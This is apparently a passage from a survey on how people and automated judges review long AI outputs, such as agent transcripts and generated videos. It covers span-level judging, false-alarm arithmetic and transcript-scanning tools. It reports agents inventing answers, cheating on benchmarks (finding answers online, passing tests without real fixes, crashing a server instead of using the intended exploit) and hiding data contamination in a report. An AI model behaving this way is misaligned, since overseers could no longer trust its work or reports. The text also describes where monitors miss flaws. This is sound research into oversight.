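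To rank outputs by their error marks, evaluators also have to convert the marks into a score. A common rule for translation subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi and colleagues point out that this penalises length, since repeating a passage and its errors doubles the penalty. Similarly, a 30-second video would lose six times as many points as a 5-second one with the same rate of errors. In Kocmi and colleagues' test, the raters' own scores produced better rankings than this formula.

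Cost is the main argument against detailed marking. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that judging a passage with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as scoring it, partly because trained experts can cost twice as much as other raters. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes most of the saving from the lighter format to dropping error categories. A video developer could drop them too if they only need to know when a video goes wrong, but would need them to decide whether to work on flicker or on hands.

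*MQM Re-Annotation* also found that giving annotators existing marks to correct improved the quality of the ratings. Correcting marks from automatic systems took only 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese-to-English translation, and 2% less for English-to-German. Having people correct an automated judge's marks on a video might therefore improve the marks without saving much work.

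### Formats for automated judges

As with long texts, the order in which two videos are presented can change an automated judge's verdict. *HumanCtrl-Bench* (2026) had a judge compare pairs of generated videos in both orders. The judge's two verdicts conflicted for 37.5% of the pairs on which video better followed the user's request, and for 19.2% on visual quality.

The benchmark counts conflicting answers as ties, which makes its tie rates hard to interpret. For task completion, 46.5% of pairs were ties, but only about 9% of pairs were ties that did not come from a conflict. For visual quality, 92.0% were ties, and about 73% did not come from a conflict. The judge apparently detected little difference in visual quality between most videos, whereas on the task its preference often changed with the order of the videos. A Rao-Kupper model fitted to these results would treat both kinds of tie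 as evidence that the videos were equally good.

Scoring one video at a time avoids the effect of order but can still be inaccurate. In MSBench, a judge rated the physical plausibility of each video from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at only 0.31 with the average human rating. A second judge's scores correlated at 0.26 with the first judge's. Averaging over each generator's videos gave steadier results, as it did for the motion metrics in *DynamicEval*, and raised the correlation between the two judges to 0.82.

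Huang and colleagues made these scores more precise by using the probabilities the judge model assigned to each possible answer. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 3, its final score is 3.6 instead of 4. This separates videos that would otherwise tie, but it can't reveal a flaw that the judge didn't detect.

*HumanCtrl-Bench* and MSBench used different videos and asked different questions, so comparing their results does not show which format is better for automated judges. A fair test would have the same judge both score and compare the same videos.

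### Choosing a format for each kind of flaw

Error marking is the best choice when someone needs to find and fix buried flaws. It can record, for example, that a hand had six fingers for five frames near the end of a video, which neither a score nor a preference can do. Marking may also make raters search more carefully, although the translation results show that they can still miss many errors. In a transcript, raters can mark an error by naming the faulty step, which is much easier than drawing boxes on a video.

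For relational flaws, asking raters a specific question probably matters more than the rating format. In a pairwise comparison, though, two clips in which a mug changes colour would tie, and the result wouldn't show that both are flawed. A scale or a "both bad" option would show this. If raters also mark the flaw, the software should let them link the two moments that conflict.

Pairwise comparison is most attractive for cumulative flaws that are hard to score on their own, such as faint flicker throughout a clip. A rater may not know whether the flicker deserves a 3 or a 4 but may easily see that one clip flickers more than another. Comparison is less useful for drift, since comparing two drifting faces might only show that they drift in different ways.

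Comparing agent transcripts would be even harder, because two agents can take entirely different routes to the same result, and a reviewer would have to read both transcripts to give one preference. Scoring each part of a transcript separately may be more practical.

Most of this advice is inference, because none of these studies gave raters videos or transcripts with known flaws and measured how many they caught in each format. The translation experiments are the closest, but they measured agreement, consistency and rankings, and had no complete list of errors from which to calculate recall. Format could have a large effect on what raters can report and only a small one on what they notice.

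## Splitting a long output into parts and combining the verdicts

An overseer can cut a long output into parts, judge each part and combine the verdicts. Each judgement is then small enough for a person or a model to make carefully. However, every extra judgement is another chance to raise a false alarm, and a relational flaw can be split between two parts.

### Parts, context and a combining rule

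A part of a transcript can be one tool call, a fixed number of steps, or everything the agent did towards one small goal. A part of a video can be a few seconds of footage, which also helps when an automated judge limits the number of frames. A judge that accepts at most 64 frames gets about two frames per second from a 30-second video, but almost 13 per second if it receives six five-second clips one at a time. A sixth finger visible for 0.2 seconds has a 43% chance of appearing in a sampled frame in the first case and is certain to appear in the second.

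The judge of each part usually needs some context from outside it. For example, an email sent at step 160 might look wrong only when compared with an instruction given at step 12. Judges may receive the original task, the neighbouring parts or a summary of earlier events. Adding more context makes each judge's input longer, which reduces the benefit of splitting.

The best way to combine the verdicts depends on what the overseer is looking for. If the overseer rejects the whole output when any part fails, a single buried flaw is enough to reject it. Averaging the scores almost hides that flaw, because if 49 parts score 5 out of 5 and one scores 1, the average is still 4.92.

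### Earlier uses of the method

Researchers split long outputs for human raters before they did so for agent transcripts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could judge each summary without reading the whole book.

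*LongEval* (Krishna et al., 2023) recommends that people checking a long summary for accuracy judge it in small units, such as clauses, instead of giving it one overall score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people labeled the individual steps of a model's solutions to math problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

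Mathematical steps are unusually well suited to being judged one at a time, since a reader can often check a step using only the problem and the lines above it. The value of an agent's web search, however, may not become clear until much later in the run.

### Judging one span at a time

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) applied the method to agent transcripts in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They all work at Deepchecks, which sells AI evaluation software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

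Their framework examines each model call and tool call as a separate span, sometimes with context from neighbouring spans. A language model scores model calls from 1 to 5 on whether they follow instructions and reason soundly, and tool calls on whether they achieve their purpose. A span fails if a score is below a set threshold. By default, the whole run fails if any span fails.

The framework also assesses the run as a whole, checking whether the agent kept to its plan, whether its tool calls addressed the goal, whether it repeated calls needlessly and whether its final answer was complete.

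Madvil and colleagues illustrate both views with a run in which an agent had to find two airflow measurements from a YouTube video. The agent never found them and made up an answer. Human annotators identified four problems in the transcript.

| Problem | Judging single spans | Judging the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found nothing relevant | Missed | Caught |
| Failure to adapt after repeated errors | Missed | Caught |
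| Tool call with invalid arguments | Caught | Missed |
| Invented answer | Caught | Caught |

One failed attempt to scroll down a page is unremarkable, so the repeated errors stand out only to a judge that sees many of them together. The invalid arguments are a buried flaw, visible in the call itself but easily missed in an overview.

The invented answer is weaker evidence for single-span judging than the table suggests. The judge gave the final answer 2 out of 5, which counts as catching the problem, but its explanation praised the answer's format and described the invented numbers as correct. A developer reading it would not have learned that the numbers were invented, and the low score may have been right by luck. The judgement of the whole run did identify the answer as fabricated.

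Madvil and colleagues then tested the framework on TRAIL, the benchmark of 148 annotated transcripts. The table compares GPT-5.4 inside the framework with GPT-5.4 reading each transcript in one go.

| | In the framework | Whole transcript at once |
|---|---|---|
| Localization accuracy, web research | 82% | 29% |
| Localization accuracy, software | 86% | 7% |
| Right span and right category, web research | 62% | 15% |
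| Right span and right category, software | 64% | 1% |
| Category F1, web research | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Category F1, software | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Splitting also meant that no transcript was too long to review. When GPT-5.4 was given whole transcripts, 6% of the web research runs and 23% of the software runs did not fit in its context window.

### What localization accuracy leaves out

Madvil and colleagues define localization accuracy as the share of reported spans that the annotators had also marked. The framework's 86% is therefore its precision, not the share of errors it found. TRAIL's software transcripts have about six faulty spans each, so a judge that reported one correct span per transcript would score 100% while missing about five others in each.

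GPT-5.4's precision on whole transcripts is also surprisingly low. By Deshpande and colleagues' span counts for TRAIL, annotators marked errors in 39% of the web research spans and 19% of the software spans. Picking spans at random should therefore be right about that often, but GPT-5.4 was right only 29% of the time on web research and 7% on software.

One possible explanation is that the judge sometimes recognised an error but named the wrong span. TRAIL identifies each span by a 16-character code, which a judge reading the whole transcript has to copy correctly. Software that presents one span at a time already has the code. If this explanation is right, part of the framework's twelvefold advantage on software runs comes from recording error locations more accurately. The category scores, which ignore location, improved much less.

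The result for relational flaws was promising, however. The framework had an F1 score of 0.58 for context handling failures, the category on which nearly every model in the original TRAIL test had scored zero.

Inconsistent labels in TRAIL limit how well any judge can score. Madvil and colleagues found a run in which an agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model call that produced it in the next two. A judge that consistently blamed the model call would be marked wrong on two of those four steps.

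Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe TRAIL's location accuracy in the opposite way, as recall, the share of annotated spans that the judge finds. Their system, Sauron, from Scale AI, splits the work by question instead of by span. It turns each of TRAIL's 21 error categories into a requirement, for example that the transcript contains no formatting errors. A model then investigates a group of related requirements by searching the transcript and reading short extracts. A separate check compares each finding with the source before the finding can count as evidence.

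With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

| | Sauron | Whole transcript at once |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans found, web research | 73% | 55% |
| Marked spans found, software | 43% | 21% |
| Found with the right category, web research | 44% | 22% |
| Found with the right category, software | 10% | 4% |
| Cost of the full test | $841 | $405 |

Sauron found about twice as many of the errors in software runs but still missed more than half of them. These figures don't measure how many of Sauron's flags were wrong. Madvil and colleagues report precision, while Sanayei and colleagues report recall, so we can't tell from their location scores which system is better.

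Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method limits performance more than the model does. Sauron's results with a cheaper model support this. Using GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron found 77% of the marked spans in web research and 57% in software for $202, half the cost of having GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in a single pass.

But the benefit may not come from giving the judge less to read. Sanayei and colleagues also tested Sauron on personal-assistant tasks, whose transcripts had a median of 53 recorded events. At that length, replacing the extracts with the full transcript tripled the cost and raised F1 by 0.01. Removing the separate check on evidence lowered F1 by 0.03.

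Giving a weak model a list of separate steps is not enough to make it a good judge. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o received the name, status and attributes of every step in TRAIL transcripts and never named the exact step that annotators had marked. Always choosing the middle step would have been right for 10% of the web research runs.

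### Process errors in successful runs

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They ran three models in two agent frameworks on 465 tasks, producing 2,790 transcripts. Each of their spans is larger than a single call and covers the work towards one immediate aim, such as finding a candidate or checking a source, so repeated searches for the same thing stay together.

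Two language models first proposed possible errors in each transcript. Two experts from a pool of seven then checked the proposals against the transcript, corrected them and added errors the models had missed. Each of the seven spent over 300 hours on this, for a total of at least 2,100 hours, or about 45 minutes per transcript. The annotation software highlighted the models' proposals in red, which probably made the work faster but may have drawn the experts' attention away from errors neither model had noticed.

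The experts marked a span as an error only if it introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent corrected did not count.

By this standard, 97.3% of failed runs contained an error, but so did 36.9% of successful ones. An evaluator who checked only the final answers would approve the successful runs that contained errors.

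In one transcript, the agent had to identify a history essay from clues about its author, who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in two years. A helper agent reported finding a historian who matched, but the transcript shows no searches to support the claim. The main agent repeated the claim, said it had verified every clue, and gave the right title. Many judges that read this transcript in one go reported no errors, perhaps because the final answer was correct.

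The experts marked errors in 2.9% of the spans in which an agent searched for information, 60.5% of those in which it made a decision, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its final answer. The definition of an error explains part of this difference, since an agent that is only searching has usually not committed to anything yet. Still, a reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the agent's decisions and then work back to the evidence for them.

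### Tracking claims with DRIFT

Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the transcripts with errors for a benchmark called TELBench. The transcripts average 12 spans, and the judge has to say which spans contain errors. They also built a judging system, DRIFT, which works in three stages:

1. **Claim ledger.** A model reads the whole transcript and lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each one, it records where the agent introduced it, where the agent began to rely on it, which later spans use it and whether it is still tentative.
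2. **Support check.** The model looks for evidence in the transcript and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. **Dependency tracing.** The model finds the spans that commit to a poorly supported claim, reuse it or put it in the final answer, and marks those spans as errors. It ignores a bad guess that the agent later dropped.

One TELBench task was to identify a snooker match from several clues, including the period when the loser turned professional. In the first span, the agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking all the clues. In the third, it called this match a strong candidate and looked into when Zhao Xintong had turned professional. In the seventh, it used Zhao's date to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won. In the eighth, it included the wrong match in its conclusion.

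Most of the simpler judges flagged only the seventh span, where the contradiction is visible. When it used Claude or DeepSeek, DRIFT flagged all four faulty spans and no others. Its ledger can connect that contradiction to the first span, where the agent chose the wrong match.

The table compares DRIFT with the same models reading each transcript in one go. F1 is for finding all the error spans.

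| Model | F1, one reading | F1, DRIFT | First error found, one reading | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 11% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.48 | 16% | 20% |

DRIFT used between 1.6 and 4.7 times as many tokens as a single reading, but the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which used more tokens than DRIFT with three of the four models but had an F1 below 0.40 with all four. When they added DRIFT's stages one at a time, the ledger produced the largest gain, and the support check and dependency tracing each improved the results further.

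DRIFT did much worse on the 400 transcripts that Wang and colleagues classed as hard. It found 31% to 41% of the error spans, depending on the model, and identified the first error in only 7% to 12% of the transcripts. This is a serious weakness for a developer who wants to fix the cause of a failure. TELBench can't measure how often DRIFT would flag a sound transcript, because every transcript in it contains an error.

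The transcripts were also short, and GPT-5.4 needed only about 6,000 tokens to read and judge an average one. That is roughly a hundredth of the length of an average software transcript in TRAIL. DRIFT builds its ledger by reading the whole transcript at once, so it splits up the judging but not the reading. It would need changes to handle a transcript longer than the model's context window.

### Searching for the decisive step with FALAT

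*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the reading, but for the narrower task of finding the decisive step in a run that has already failed.

FALAT first has a model describe how the task should normally proceed. The model sees the task and the wrong final answer but not the agent's intermediate steps, so a consistent but mistaken line of reasoning can't mislead it. FALAT then cuts the transcript into separate windows, summarises each one at two levels of detail, and picks out suspicious steps. The model labels how these steps relate, for example whether a later step builds on an earlier one, corrects it or ignores it. FALAT uses these labels to eliminate steps whose effects never reached the final answer. Finally, the model chooses from up to three remaining steps the one that would have saved the run if the agent had got it right, and compares that step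 with those on either side.

Rafi and colleagues tested FALAT on the Who&When collection of failed runs. At best, it identified the exact faulty step in 46% of the shorter runs and 29% of the longer ones, compared with 37% and 17% for an earlier system, CHIEF. There were only 58 longer runs, so 29% is about 17 runs. When answers within five steps of the right one were counted as correct, FALAT's best result on the longer runs rose to 53%. An answer that close may be enough to show a reviewer where to start reading.

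The summaries mattered most. Without them, a small model's accuracy fell from 42% to 32% on the shorter runs and from 22% to 17% on the longer ones.

Good results on Who&When may not carry over to other transcripts. When Qi and colleagues tested CHIEF on software runs averaging 120 steps, it found the decisive step in only 2% of them. FALAT's results come from Who&When alone. FALAT also relies on a model to predict whether correcting a step would have saved the run, and nobody reran the agent with the step corrected.

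### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound parts, and one flag is enough to fail a run. If the judge's mistakes on different parts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with n sound parts is:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate per part)ⁿ

Suppose a judge is right about 98% of sound parts, its errors are independent, and a run fails if the judge flags any part. The judge would then fail 64% of flawless 50-part runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

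| Parts in the run | 2% false alarms per part | 0.1% false alarms per part |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

In practice, a judge's mistakes are often related. A judge that misunderstands a rule may flag the same harmless action in every part where it occurs. False alarms are then concentrated in fewer runs, so the chance that a given run has at least one is lower than the formula gives.

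One remedy is to require stronger evidence before flagging a part. Keeping the false-alarm rate for a 50-part run at 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per part. But this lowers recall. A judge that catches 80% of flawed parts at a false-alarm rate of 2% will catch only about 42% at a rate of 0.1%, if its sensitivity (d′) stays the same.

Another remedy is to fail a run only if several parts fail. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that failing a long run over one formatting slip can be too harsh, and their software allows a rule like this. In the 50-part example, requiring two flags cuts the chance of wrongly failing a run from 64% to 26%. But a run whose only fault is the command that switches off the password check could then pass, even though the judge flagged that command.

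Rechecking the flagged parts avoids much of this trade-off. A sound run in the example produces one false flag on average, so a second judge or a person would have little to read. If the recheck rejected nine out of ten false flags, the chance of wrongly failing a run would drop to about 10%. Recall would fall only to the extent that the recheck also rejected real flaws. Sauron's evidence check and DRIFT's dependency tracing work somewhat like this, since both systems examine a first suspicion further before reaching a verdict.

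### Flaws that cross a boundary

Splitting can also hide relational flaws. Suppose software cuts a transcript into separate windows of w steps, and a flaw consists of a mismatch between two steps that are g steps apart. If the flaw is equally likely to start anywhere in a window, the chance that one window contains both steps is:

P(same window) = max(0, 1 − g/w)

With windows of 20 steps, two steps 5 apart fall in the same window 75% of the time, and two steps 20 apart never do. The instruction at step 12 and the email at step 160 are 148 steps apart, so only a window of at least 149 steps could contain both.

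Overlapping windows help when two steps are a short distance g apart. If a new window of w steps starts every s steps, the chance that at least one window contains both steps becomes min(1, (w − g)/s) for g < w.

| Distance between the steps | Separate windows of 20 | Windows of 20, starting every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 or more | 0% | 0% |

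A 200-step transcript splits into 10 separate windows or 19 overlapping ones, so overlap nearly doubles the reading. If each window has a 2% chance of a false alarm, overlap also raises the chance of at least one from 18% to as much as 32%.

A judge could also read every pair of separate windows, which would let the judge see any two steps together. For 200 steps split into ten windows, that means 45 pairs and nine times as much reading as going through the transcript once. Even this would not reliably reveal a cumulative flaw. If an agent drops twenty small reservations from the bridge briefing over the whole run, each pair of windows shows only a few of them.

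Summaries can carry information over any distance. The judge of step 160 could receive a short account of the first 159 steps, including the instruction at step 12. But the summary's writer must decide what matters before knowing what will go wrong. The instruction would probably be included, but the omission of a single reservation from the briefing might seem too trivial to mention. A summary based on the agent's own account can also repeat the agent's false claims, which is how agents' reports mislead human reviewers. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that FALAT can miss connections between distant windows despite its summaries.

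A ledger is more exact because it records particular items and where each came from, so a judge can return to the original wording. With an entry for the instruction at step 12, a judge could much more easily recognise the email at step 160 as a violation. A ledger for a video could similarly note that the mug was red when the camera turned away, but all of these experiments used transcripts.

But a ledger contains only the sorts of item its designers thought to include. DRIFT's ledger records claims that affect an answer, which suits research tasks. The command that switches off a password check is not a claim, so it would not be recorded, and an agent could repeat a tool call hundreds of times without adding an entry. For very long transcripts, software would also have to build the ledger one window at a time, and might leave out a detail that seemed unimportant when it appeared but became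 important a hundred steps later.

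## Software that helps reviewers search transcripts

A ledger or a span-by-span judge helps an overseer examine one run. An organisation that tests agents may have thousands of runs, and its reviewers first need to know which to open and where to look. Tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout use a language model to read the transcripts and point reviewers to passages worth checking.

### Docent

The research organisation Transluce released Docent in 2025. In the current version, the user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, and the agent writes a short program called an analysis plan. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the 2026 documentation, describes two main kinds of step. A query selects or counts runs by recorded facts, such as the model or the score, without using a language model. A reading step gives a language model whatever a query selected and asks a question about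 it.

A plan for finding out what tends to go wrong might work like this:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A model reads each transcript separately and summarises the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries.
4. A model sorts the summaries into five to ten categories.

The user can then have a model divide each category further, until the categories are specific enough for a developer to fix something.

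To search for one behaviour, the user changes the question in the second step, for example to whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. The model can answer "match" or "no match" and cite passages in its explanation. Docent's refinement tools help turn vague descriptions such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric. Transluce suggests having experts label some runs to inform the judge, and the same labels can measure how well the judge performs.

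Docent can also write a report that cites the runs behind each claim. But as Transluce points out, a step can cite only the items it received directly. In the plan above, the model that forms the categories receives only summaries, so a reviewer checking a category has to trace it back through the second step to the transcripts.

Clustering transcript summaries is better suited to finding common failures than rare ones. Summaries can leave out important details, and a mistake that occurs in only one run out of 100 may be grouped into a broad category such as "configuration errors" even if the summary mentions it. For a rare and serious failure, searching every transcript for that behaviour is safer.

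Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a real one. It recommends measuring each run separately, for instance by how long the agent spent exploring files, and then comparing the measurements.

### Inspect Scout

*A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs. Its basic unit is a *scanner*, a function that takes part or all of a transcript and returns a result. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a scanner can search for fixed text, such as "password", or ask a language model a question. Users can also write their own scanners. Results can include references to particular messages, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence.

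Scout can divide a transcript that exceeds the model's context window into chunks, but this is safe for only some flaws. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* notes that a scanner can recognise a tool timeout from a single call but needs the full context to detect inconsistency across a conversation.

The guide illustrates the process with agents that attempted Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The agents scored unexpectedly low, and some had refused to carry out key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that used different words. The researchers then wrote a language-model scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They ran it on whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

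To validate a scanner, users label some transcripts by hand, and Scout compares the scanner's answers with the labels. On 400 samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and it chose the right category 99% of the time. These scores are excellent, but refusals are often explicit, and one researcher supplied the labels. The researchers also changed the definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the results, then checked the new version against the same validation set, which was a weaker test than using a fresh set.

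A scanner that works with one model may fail with another. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, a 2026 project that used Scout to check models' written reasoning, tried three models in the same role. It reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return a valid answer, and that many rounds of changes did not give satisfactory results until the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6.

Transect, which builds on Scout, combines the results of several scanners on one timeline and links each label to the turns it came from. Pilditch and colleagues used the timeline to show that an agent working on a machine-learning paper spent most of its effort on operational work and writing, with little sustained work on hypotheses. Sub-agents generated 89% of the tokens. However, Transect's standard scanner labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, so a sub-agent that did something else would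 be mislabeled. Pilditch and colleagues warn that such tools could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

### Transcript review at two government institutes

In an early review, the AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking challenges by agents based on nine models, an average of ten attempts per model at each challenge. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

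The review found several reasons for failure. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said something like "the task can't be solved". Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. An evaluator who saw only the pass rates could have mistaken a refusal or a set-up problem for a lack of hacking skill.

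The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for agents that passed tasks without doing what the tasks were meant to test. It built a tool that uses language models to read transcripts and flag suspected cheating. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the answer online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
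| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code that contained the fix | o3: 2 in 498 tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the problem | o4-mini: 5 in 498 tasks |
| CVE-Bench | Achieved the required effect without using the intended security hole | Several models, on several of 15 tasks |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw that would send a server into an infinite loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success.

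Random sampling can easily miss such cases. A reviewer who read 50 of o4-mini's 498 transcripts at random would have had only a 41% chance of opening at least one of the five in the table.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the institute developed its tool for reviewing transcripts. The institute first told reviewer models to flag too much, such as every internet search, because people could discard false alarms but could not recover cases the models never flagged. Disagreements between models helped reveal unclear rules. The models had often mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating, and they became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task.

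In response to the findings, CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also clarified the instructions, including a new rule that agents must use the specified security hole on CVE-Bench. Checking every reported case kept false alarms out of the table but could not reveal cheating that the tool missed, and CAISI acknowledges there may have been some.

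### Decisions that a user should check

People can often recognise cheating once they see it. Many important decisions are harder to judge because they are reasonable in themselves but may not be what the user wanted. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built three benchmarks of 100 examples each to test how well automated judges identify such decisions.

| Benchmark | Material | What the judge has to find |
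|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Code, and a task document from which researchers deleted about five requirements | Important behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies |
| SilentSwap | A complete document, and code in which researchers changed five behaviours | The changes, none of which makes the existing tests fail |
| FeedbackTrace | The record of a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to something | The decision that the agent should have asked the user to confirm |

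Only FeedbackTrace uses transcripts. In one example, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. This flaw is relational because deleting old data may be sensible in another project.

Sun and colleagues divided each FeedbackTrace transcript into *evidence units*, each with an identifier. Each paragraph of an agent's message is one unit, with any block of code kept whole, and each tool call and its result form another. The judge must describe the decision and cite one or two units that support the description. It can read the user's messages but can't cite them as evidence, and it doesn't see the later objection.

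The researchers also tested the *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*, a way of organising the transcript. Fixed rules group the units into behaviours, each made up of a user's request and the agent's actions and response. The rules then group behaviours by task and record explicit links between tasks. Because the rules build the graph without a language model and the judge still reads the original text, the method avoids the risk that a summary leaves something out.

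The table gives results for five of the eight models on FeedbackTrace. "Evidence found" is the share of sessions in which the judge cited at least one reference unit. Two other language models assigned the decision score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives half credit for a partial match.

| Judge | Evidence found, plain transcript | Evidence found, graph | Decision score, plain transcript | Decision score, graph |
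|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graph helped all eight models find evidence, by 3 to 12 percentage points. A gain of 6 points is only six of the 100 sessions, but chance is a less likely explanation because every model improved. On SilentSwap, scores for locating the changed code ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 without the graph and from 0.41 to 0.71 with it.

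The task was harder with longer transcripts. For three of the models, the average share of sessions in which evidence was found fell from 67% in the shortest third of transcripts to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

These scores may understate what the models can do, because Sun and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off or set to low. But the test was easier than real oversight in one respect, because the judges were told that every session contained a decision worth raising and that every SilentSwap task contained exactly five changes.

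In a separate test without that advantage, three models had to say whether a session contained anything the user should know about, and half of the 100 sessions contained nothing of that kind. The last column gives d′, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Input | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Plain transcript | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| | Graph | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
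| Kimi K3 | Plain transcript | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
| | Graph | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Plain transcript | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| | Graph | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

With the plain transcript, all three models were barely better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Luna's high recall means little because the model flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 improved the most with the graph, mainly by raising fewer false alarms, but it still missed almost half of the sessions that mattered.

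Better retrieval alone would not fix most of these misses. In the two benchmarks that required the judge to search through code, Sun and colleagues found that in 69% to 81% of the failures they examined, the judge had the relevant code in view but did not correctly identify what was wrong.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, 8 of 80 extra training examples came from the test data. Without the system, Codex reported an improvement of 3.3 percentage points and did not mention the overlap. With it, Codex found the overlap, told the user and kept the original version. The researchers ran each task once with the system and once without. The system also gave Codex checklists and prompted it to review its work, so the graph may not have caused the difference.

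### Whether reviewers become more accurate

There is good evidence that these tools can find real problems. Docent, for example, revealed that the hacking benchmark InterCode lacked software packages that agents were trying to use. Transluce reports that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. CAISI's confirmed cases are similarly convincing. But neither result shows how many problems the tools missed, or whether people would have found the same problems without them.

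No controlled study appears to have tested whether Docent, Inspect Scout, Transect or the behaviour graph makes human reviewers more accurate. The closest evidence is from *AgentGUI* (2026), which tested a different tool. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two transcripts, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. They answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. The questions, on topics such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced, tested whether people could look things up, which is easier than noticing a flaw nobody has asked about. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge whether an agent's answer was right, their new interface increased speed and confidence but not accuracy.

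A reviewer who reads only what a model flags also inherits the model's misses:

combined recall = model's recall × share of flagged flaws that the reviewer recognises

If a reviewer read only the sessions that GLM-5.3 flagged using the graph, the two together would catch at most 54% of the real problems. If the reviewer recognised 90% of the real problems in those sessions, the total would fall to 49% (0.54 × 0.90).

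Reviewers can find the flaws a scanner missed only by reading some of the transcripts it didn't flag. *Seven simple steps* recommends reviewing a sample of these, ideally with raters who don't know what the scanner decided. The sample has to be fairly large when flaws are rare. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 6,000 transcripts, and a reviewer reads 300 of the other 5,800 at random and finds nothing wrong. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts are flawed, but that could still be nearly 60 transcripts. This also holds only if the reviewer would notice every flaw in the 300, and people are especially likely to miss flaws when nearly everything they read is sound.

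## How to test whether an overseer catches these flaws

Planting flaws is a more direct way to find out what an overseer misses, because the tester then knows where the flaws are. Software engineers have done something similar since the 1970s. In *mutation testing*, they put small errors into a working program and count how many its tests catch.

### Planted faults and their clean originals

Mohammadi planted faults in transcripts from a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly in six steps, ending with a reply to the customer. Software then changed one step, for instance by deleting the eligibility check, and reran the rest so that the tool results stayed consistent. This produced 50 runs for each of six fault types, to go with 100 clean runs.

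Four of the fault types left the reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply received the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one, so it could not detect these faults. Yet Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type.

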